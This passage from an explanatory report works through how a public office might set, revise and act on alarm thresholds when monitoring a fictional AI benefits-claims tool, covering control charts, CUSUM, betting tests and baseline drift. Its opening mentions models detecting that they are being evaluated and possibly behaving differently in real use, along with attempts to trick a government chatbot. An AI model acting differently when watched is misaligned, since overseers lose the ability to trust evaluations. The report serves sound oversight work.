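of its tasks. A deployer that sets a threshold of 98% for each step would therefore be accepting failure in a third of its tasks, perhaps without noticing. Tests before launch may also flatter the agent. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

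The override rate also depends on the denominator, which should be the number of actions reviewed. If staff review 1,000 of 10,000 actions and correct 30, the rate is 3%, not 0.3%. If they review only the actions that look suspicious, 3% is a poor estimate of the rate for the other 9,000.

Because unauthorised actions are rare, a good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. During its two public pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into giving an inappropriate response, and the safeguards stopped all of them. By the rule of three, the true proportion of attempts that succeed could still be as high as 3 / 508, or about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, assuming that future attempts resemble past ones. The count may also omit attempts that nobody recognised. A chatbot that fails in this way produces embarrassing text, but an agent with access to people's records could redirect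 somebody's benefit payments.

Guidance from 2026 doesn't establish how many such failures are acceptable. Rao and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring as "nascent". The framework that the OCC gave its bank examiners in November links thresholds to an agent's autonomy and the consequences of a failure, but it leaves each bank to adjust those thresholds.

That link suggests setting a separate limit for each harm. A deployer might review the address agent if its completion rate drops below 90% in a month, because someone whose task fails can still fill in the form. A single payment to the wrong person should probably trigger a review. Even that review comes too late for the first victim, so a deployer would do better to have a person approve each hard-to-reverse action before the agent carries it out.

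## A worked example: setting and revising the threshold for a benefits-claims tool

Setting a separate limit for each harm, as a deployer might for the address agent, takes some arithmetic. The benefits office needs to do this arithmetic for its goal of keeping valid claims moving, but that goal is still too vague to calculate with. In this example, the office and its figures are fictional, and the binomial probabilities are exact apart from rounding.

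Suppose the office rewrites the goal so that no more than 6% of valid claims may be wrongly delayed. A claim counts as wrongly delayed if the money arrives more than two days late because the tool flagged the claim or because staff were busy with other claims it had flagged. The computer records payment dates, but staff have to read the file to confirm that a claim was valid and find out what delayed it, so each month they audit 400 valid claims chosen at random. In the first year they find that 4% were wrongly delayed, and the office adopts this as its baseline. If the office handles 10,000 valid claims a month, 4% is 400 people and 6% is 600.

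A year of audits is worth waiting for because a single month's result of 4% would have a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could already be almost 6%. With the year's 4,800 audits, the margin is about 0.6 points.

### Two alarm lines

At the baseline rate, an audit of 400 claims should find 16 wrongly delayed ones. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

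√(400 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 3.9

Two standard deviations above 16 is 23.8, and three is 27.8. Since the office counts whole claims, it could raise an alarm at 24 or at 28. The chance of reaching a line c when the true rate is p is

P(X ≥ c) = Σₖ₌c⁴⁰⁰ C(400, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

| | Alarm at 24 | Alarm at 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in a month (true rate 4%) | 3.4% | 0.34% |
| Average time between false alarms | 30 months | 24 years |
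| Chance of an alarm in a month (true rate 6%) | 53% | 23% |
| Average time to an alarm (true rate 6%) | 1.9 months | 4.4 months |

The figure is only 53% because the threshold of 24 out of 400 is exactly 6%, so at a true rate of 6% the count falls on either side of it about equally often. With a threshold of 28, the office would wait for an audit result of 7%, which is already above its own limit.

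### What each mistake costs

Three standard deviations is the customary choice in manufacturing, but custom doesn't know what a late payment costs a claimant. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing a month in which the true rate is 6%, and q the share of months in which it is. The line at 24 catches 30 percentage points more of the bad months and adds 3 points of false alarms in the good ones. It is therefore the cheaper line when

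q × 0.30 × M > (1 − q) × 0.03 × F

Suppose an investigation takes $2,000 of staff time, so F is $2,000. In a bad month, 200 more people wait for money, and the office values the harm to each, perhaps a late fee on the rent, at $50. M is then $10,000, five times F. A threshold of 24 is cheaper than 28 if the tool is at 6% in more than about one month in fifty. An office that expects this to happen less often should use 28.

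The $50 is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. The office's accounts show the $2,000 but not the $50, so a manager who looked only at the budget would always choose the line at 28.

### What a larger audit buys

A bigger sample reduces both errors. In the table, the alarm stays two standard deviations above the baseline, and each file takes an assumed 15 minutes.

| Claims audited | Alarm line | Line as a rate | False alarms | Chance of catching 6% | Staff time a month |
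|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 3.4% | 53% | 100 hours |
| 800 | 44 | 5.5% | 2.3% | 74% | 200 hours |
| 1,600 | 80 | 5.0% | 2.7% | 96% | 400 hours |

If the office audits 1,600 claims, it can set its threshold at 5% and detect a problem before it reaches the limit. But the audit would take 400 hours, the work of two or three full-time employees, who might do more good by checking flagged claims faster. Doubling the audit to 800 claims seems a reasonable compromise if delay is the office's main worry.

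### Ten metrics at once

The office will also want to track fraud found, complaints, appeals and differences between groups. If it checks ten such metrics every month, each with a 3.4% chance of a false alarm, it should expect

10 × 12 × 0.034 ≈ 4

false alarms a year, even if nothing is wrong. Bzik, writing for the standards body ASTM, gives a more extreme case: a machine that takes a measurement every four minutes, with limits at three standard deviations, will produce nearly one false alarm a day.

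With the sensitive lines, the ten metrics would average four false alarms a year whether or not they are related. If they are related, the alarms tend to arrive together, and a manager who sees three in one week may take them for independent warnings when a single odd batch of claims caused them all. With the stricter lines, the ten metrics would give about one false alarm every two and a half years. A sensible arrangement would keep the sensitive line for metrics tied to a documented goal and use the stricter one for the rest.

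### Control charts and cumulative sums

Plotting the monthly count against lines like these makes a control chart, a tool factories have used for about a century. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends such charts for AI in hospitals. Most charts also have a lower line, and a count of 8 or fewer would be worth checking because it would occur by chance in only 2% of months.

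The benefits office needs to check its baseline data for unusual months. The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes an iterative process of calculating the lines, investigating any point outside them, removing the point if it has a known cause that can be prevented in future, and calculating again. Suppose the office skips this process, and a computer failure pushed the rate to 10% in one month of an otherwise normal year. The baseline is then 4.5%, and the alarm line moves from 24 to 27. This reduces the chance of catching a true rate of 6% from 53% to 29%.

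A control chart of this kind also forgets. Counts of 22, 23 and 23 in successive months would raise no alarm, although together they are well above what a 4% rate should produce. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps track of them:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is this month's count and k is a reference value. Each month the office adds the excess over k to a running sum, resets the sum to zero if it would go negative, and raises an alarm if it reaches a limit h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is halfway between the baseline and the shifted level the user wants to detect. Here those are 16 and 24, so k is 20. With h set at 8, the sums for the three months are 2, 5 and 8, so the alarm goes off in the third month.

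This version would give a false alarm about once in 12 or 13 years and take about 2.7 months on average to react to a true rate of 6%. A single-month threshold of 27 has nearly the same false alarm rate but takes 3.4 months. The faster reaction does not make up for an audit that is too small.

Hospitals used this method long before they had AI to monitor. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used births from 2001 to 2004 as the baseline for monitoring newborns in poor condition in 2005. They designed the chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds, which is almost the same relative change as a rise from 4% to 6%. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, stress that a chart's results depend on the number of cases and the baseline failure rate, so a smaller benefits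 office would have to calculate its own limit h.

Raising the alarm limit can prevent many false alarms while missing few additional shifts. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring for clinical risk models, introduced artificial shifts into 48 runs and tried several CUSUM limits. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, and the monitor still detected the shift in 38 runs, down from 41, but detection took twice as long on average.

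### A test that allows constant checking

With the monthly line at 24, the office has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm within five years. If it looked at the running figures every day, it would have even more chances to be unlucky. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a test that stays valid however often somebody looks. It works like a bet against the claim that the rate is within the limit:

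Mₜ = Πᵢ₌₁ᵗ (1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε))

For each audited claim, zᵢ is 1 if it was wrongly delayed and 0 if not. The limit ε is 0.06, and λᵢ is the stake, which the office may set using only earlier claims. The balance M starts at 1, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of a false alarm that the office will accept. If δ is 5%, the alarm goes off at a balance of 20.

With a constant stake of 0.5, each wrongly delayed claim multiplies the balance by 1.47 and each other claim multiplies it by 0.97. As long as the true rate stays at or below 6%, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate jumps to 9% as soon as the test starts, a month with 36 delayed claims gives

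1.47³⁶ × 0.97³⁶⁴ ≈ 16

and a second such month takes the balance to about 260, far past the alarm.

The guarantee makes detection slow. At a true rate of 7%, even the best possible stake would need roughly 3,500 audited claims, or nine months, to raise the alarm. Good performance also shrinks the balance. One typical month at 4% multiplies it by about 0.004, so a tool that worked well for a year could then fail for a long time before the balance recovered. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) avoids this by treating any balance below 1 as 1 before the next bet. This weakens the guarantee, and the chance of a false alarm within the first m checks is now at most m divided by the alarm level. If the office updates the balance monthly and sets the alarm at 240, that limit is 12 / 240 = 5% for the first year. Two months at 9% would still be enough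 to trigger the alarm.

The alarm lines are used to detect whether the rate has moved away from 4%. A count of 24 suggests that it has, which is a good reason to investigate. The betting test is used to check whether the office has broken its 6% limit, and a balance of 240 is strong evidence that it has.

### When the answers are late or missing

So far, every audit has produced a clear answer within the month. Suppose instead that half of the wrongful delays come to light only later, when claimants appeal. At the baseline rate, the office would know by the end of the month of about 8 of the 16 cases it will eventually find. If it compared this early count with the usual line of 24, it would almost never act. It should compare the early count with the early baseline of 8, which puts the two-standard-deviation line at 14. False alarms stay at about 3%, but the chance of catching a true rate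 of 6% falls from 53% to 32%. The office can count the same month again when the appeals are in.

Missing answers are worse, because waiting doesn't help. Say the auditors find 18 wrongly delayed claims but can't settle 20 of the 400 files. Leaving out the unsettled files gives 18 / 380 = 4.7%, which looks fine. If all 20 were wrongly delayed, the rate would be 38 / 400 = 9.5%. The true figure is probably much closer to 4.7%, but files may be hard to settle because something went wrong with them. The office could report both figures and set a separate limit on unsettled files.

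Tracking an earlier outcome can shorten the wait. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest that a hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival could also track how well it predicts 5-day survival. They also warn that a useful tool changes the outcomes used to judge it, because doctors treat the patients it flags. The office's fraud goal has a similar problem. If the tool deters fraudsters, a smaller share of flagged claims will prove fraudulent, and the tool will seem to be getting worse even though it is working. The random checks help reveal this, since the share of fraud would fall among them too.

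### Getting more from few audits

The office can estimate the share of valid claims wrongly delayed more precisely, with the same number of audits, by sampling flagged claims more heavily. Suppose the tool flags 700 of the month's 10,000 valid claims, and 350 of those are wrongly delayed, along with 50 of the other 9,300. A random audit of 400 would include only about 28 flagged claims. If the office instead audits 200 claims from each group and weights the results by group size, the standard error of the estimate falls from 0.98 to 0.54 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 1,300 audits to match that. The alarm lines of 24 and 28 would no longer apply, because they assume a simple random sample.

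Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine such groups with a model's own scores to choose which cases to check. On handwritten digits, where errors were rare, 100 checks were as informative as about 900 random ones. On credit card defaults, where the model was wrong 19% of the time, the gain was only about 40%. In one medical dataset, choosing cases by score alone did slightly worse than choosing at random, but adding the groups corrected this.

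Another approach is to have a second model judge the claims that staff don't have time to read, and to correct its errors with the audited ones. For instance, the model might find wrongful delays in 5.2% of 6,000 unaudited claims. On the 400 audited claims, it finds 5.5% where staff find 4.5%. It seems to overcount by a point, so the estimate is

5.2% + (4.5% − 5.5%) = 4.2%

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn this correction into an alarm that needs no assumptions about the second model's accuracy. They tested it with one true answer for every 15 model-made ones. When a language model's error rate crossed the limit at step 280, their alarm went off at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true answers. A better second model shortened the delay further. The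 gain is fairly modest, and the default setting allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many offices would find too high.

Their alarm also tracks the average error since monitoring began. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses the same kind of average as a sign that a model may have to go offline for retraining. This average changes slowly when a tool has a long good record. After two years at 4%, a jump to 9% would not push the average above 6% until the 17th month. An office using this method should restart the average from time to time.

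Cao's experiments with US census data are a good argument against dropping the audits and watching only the incoming claims. When a model that predicted income in California was used in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota, its inputs shifted by similar amounts in both places. But its error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore lets a change in the inputs trigger more checking but never an alarm. The benefits office could use the population stability index that way, doubling its audit for a month when the index jumps. However, a harmless change can trigger a great deal of checking. In Cao's tests, the monitor sometimes triggered checks on nearly every answer.

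Nguyen and colleagues go further and detect deterioration without any outcome data from after launch. Their guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and the detection rate varied noticeably from run to run. For an office that can read 400 files a month, such a method makes more sense as an addition to that review than as a replacement for it.

### A response ladder

An alarm needs a planned response, or the manager who receives it will have to invent one under pressure. The office could write down three steps:

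| Step | Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 24 or more in a month, or a cumulative sum of 8 | Check the audit, look for a cause, and audit another 400 claims within two weeks | Team manager |
| Restrict | 28 or more in a month, or 24 or more again in the repeat audit | Flag only as many claims as staff can check in two days | Head of the benefits service |
| Suspend | The betting test reaches its alarm level, or two months of restrictions don't help | Stop acting on the tool's flags and return to random checks | The official who accepted the risk |

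The investigation should begin with the audit. NIST's *Remedial actions*, a page from its engineering statistics handbook, lists chance, a glitch in the measurement and a recording error as causes that call for no change to the process. Chance is a convenient explanation, so the repeat audit tests it. A second count of 24 or more is about 16 times as likely at a true rate of 6% as at 4%. A count below 24 is weaker evidence for the 4% rate, because a true rate of 6% would still produce one 47% of the time. The team should keep looking for a cause for at least another month before it closes the case.

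Restricting the tool protects claimants but lets some fraud through, because staff will check fewer suspicious claims. The table therefore assigns the decision to someone responsible for both protecting claimants and catching fraud.

The benefits office can suspend use of the tool while leaving the software running. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI that coordinates clinical work, uses a "shadow mode", in which the system records its verdicts but nobody acts on them. If a threshold produces too many alerts, it goes back to shadow mode until independent clinicians have reviewed a new sample of cases. The benefits office could run its tool in shadow mode too, and count how many valid claims it would have flagged. But a tool in shadow mode doesn't delay any claims, so the office can't measure actual delays until it brings the tool back into use, ideally for a small share of claims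 at first.

### Which changes need a new baseline

In *ClinGuard*, a new pathway, a new set of policies or a new acting model invalidates the old baseline. For the benefits office, the list might look like this:

| Change | New baseline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider supplies a new model | Yes, once it has passed its acceptance test | The old figures describe a different tool |
| The office moves the decision cutoff | Yes | The number of flagged claims changes at once |
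| Parliament changes the benefit rules | Yes | Different people claim, and "valid" means something else |
| The office changes how it audits | Yes, after a month of auditing both ways | The old and new rates aren't comparable |
| Half the checking staff leave | No | The alarm exists to reveal the longer waits |
| Fraudsters or claimants gradually change | No | This is drift, which the office wants to detect |
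| A year has passed | No | Nothing about the tool or its use has changed |

The office replaces the baseline when a known change has made the old comparison meaningless, but not just because the result is unwelcome. This is harder to judge in some cases, such as when the office deliberately cuts its checking staff. A manager could call the longer waits normal, but claimants would still be worse off.

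### How 4% becomes 8.5%

Resetting the baseline every January can hide a gradual rise in the true rate. If the office always sets the alarm two points above the new baseline and the true rate rises by 1.5 points a year, the alarm may never go off.

| Year | Baseline | Alarm | True rate at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% |

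The true rate never gets high enough to trigger the alarm, but the tool now wrongly delays 850 people a month instead of 400. The office has exceeded its own 6% limit since sometime in the second year.

Real audits are noisier than this table. At a true rate of 5.5%, a sample of 400 reaches 24 in more than a third of months, so the first year would probably end with a few alarms. The investigators might well find nothing broken, and in January the new baseline would stop most of the alarms, so everybody involved could believe that the problem had gone away.

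The remedy is an outer limit that comes from the goal and doesn't move with the baseline. If B is the current baseline in percent, the alarm belongs at

min(B + 2, 6)

With a baseline of 4%, this changes nothing. With a baseline of 5.5%, the alarm threshold stays at 6% instead of moving to 7.5%. That is only half a percentage point above the baseline, and the office would need to audit more than 8,000 claims for that gap to equal two standard deviations. In practice, it would have to fix the tool or accept frequent alarms. To raise the threshold, it has to change the documented goal, and the official who accepted the original risk should have to approve the change in writing.

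Repeated software updates can cause the same slide, as with the yearly retraining of the brain-scan software. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They simulated a manufacturer whose every update made one measure 2.5 points worse and another 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Both measures ended up significantly worse under a policy that compared each update only with the previous version, but comparing it with all earlier approved versions kept the decline under control.

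A fixed limit isn't enough by itself. In another of their simulations, the updates improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. A policy that compared them only with the original version did badly because it let the manufacturer lose everything it had gained. The benefits office would have the same problem if a better model cut wrongful delays to 2% and the office kept only the 6% limit, because the rate could triple before anyone had to act. With a new baseline of 2%, the alarm moves down to 4%.
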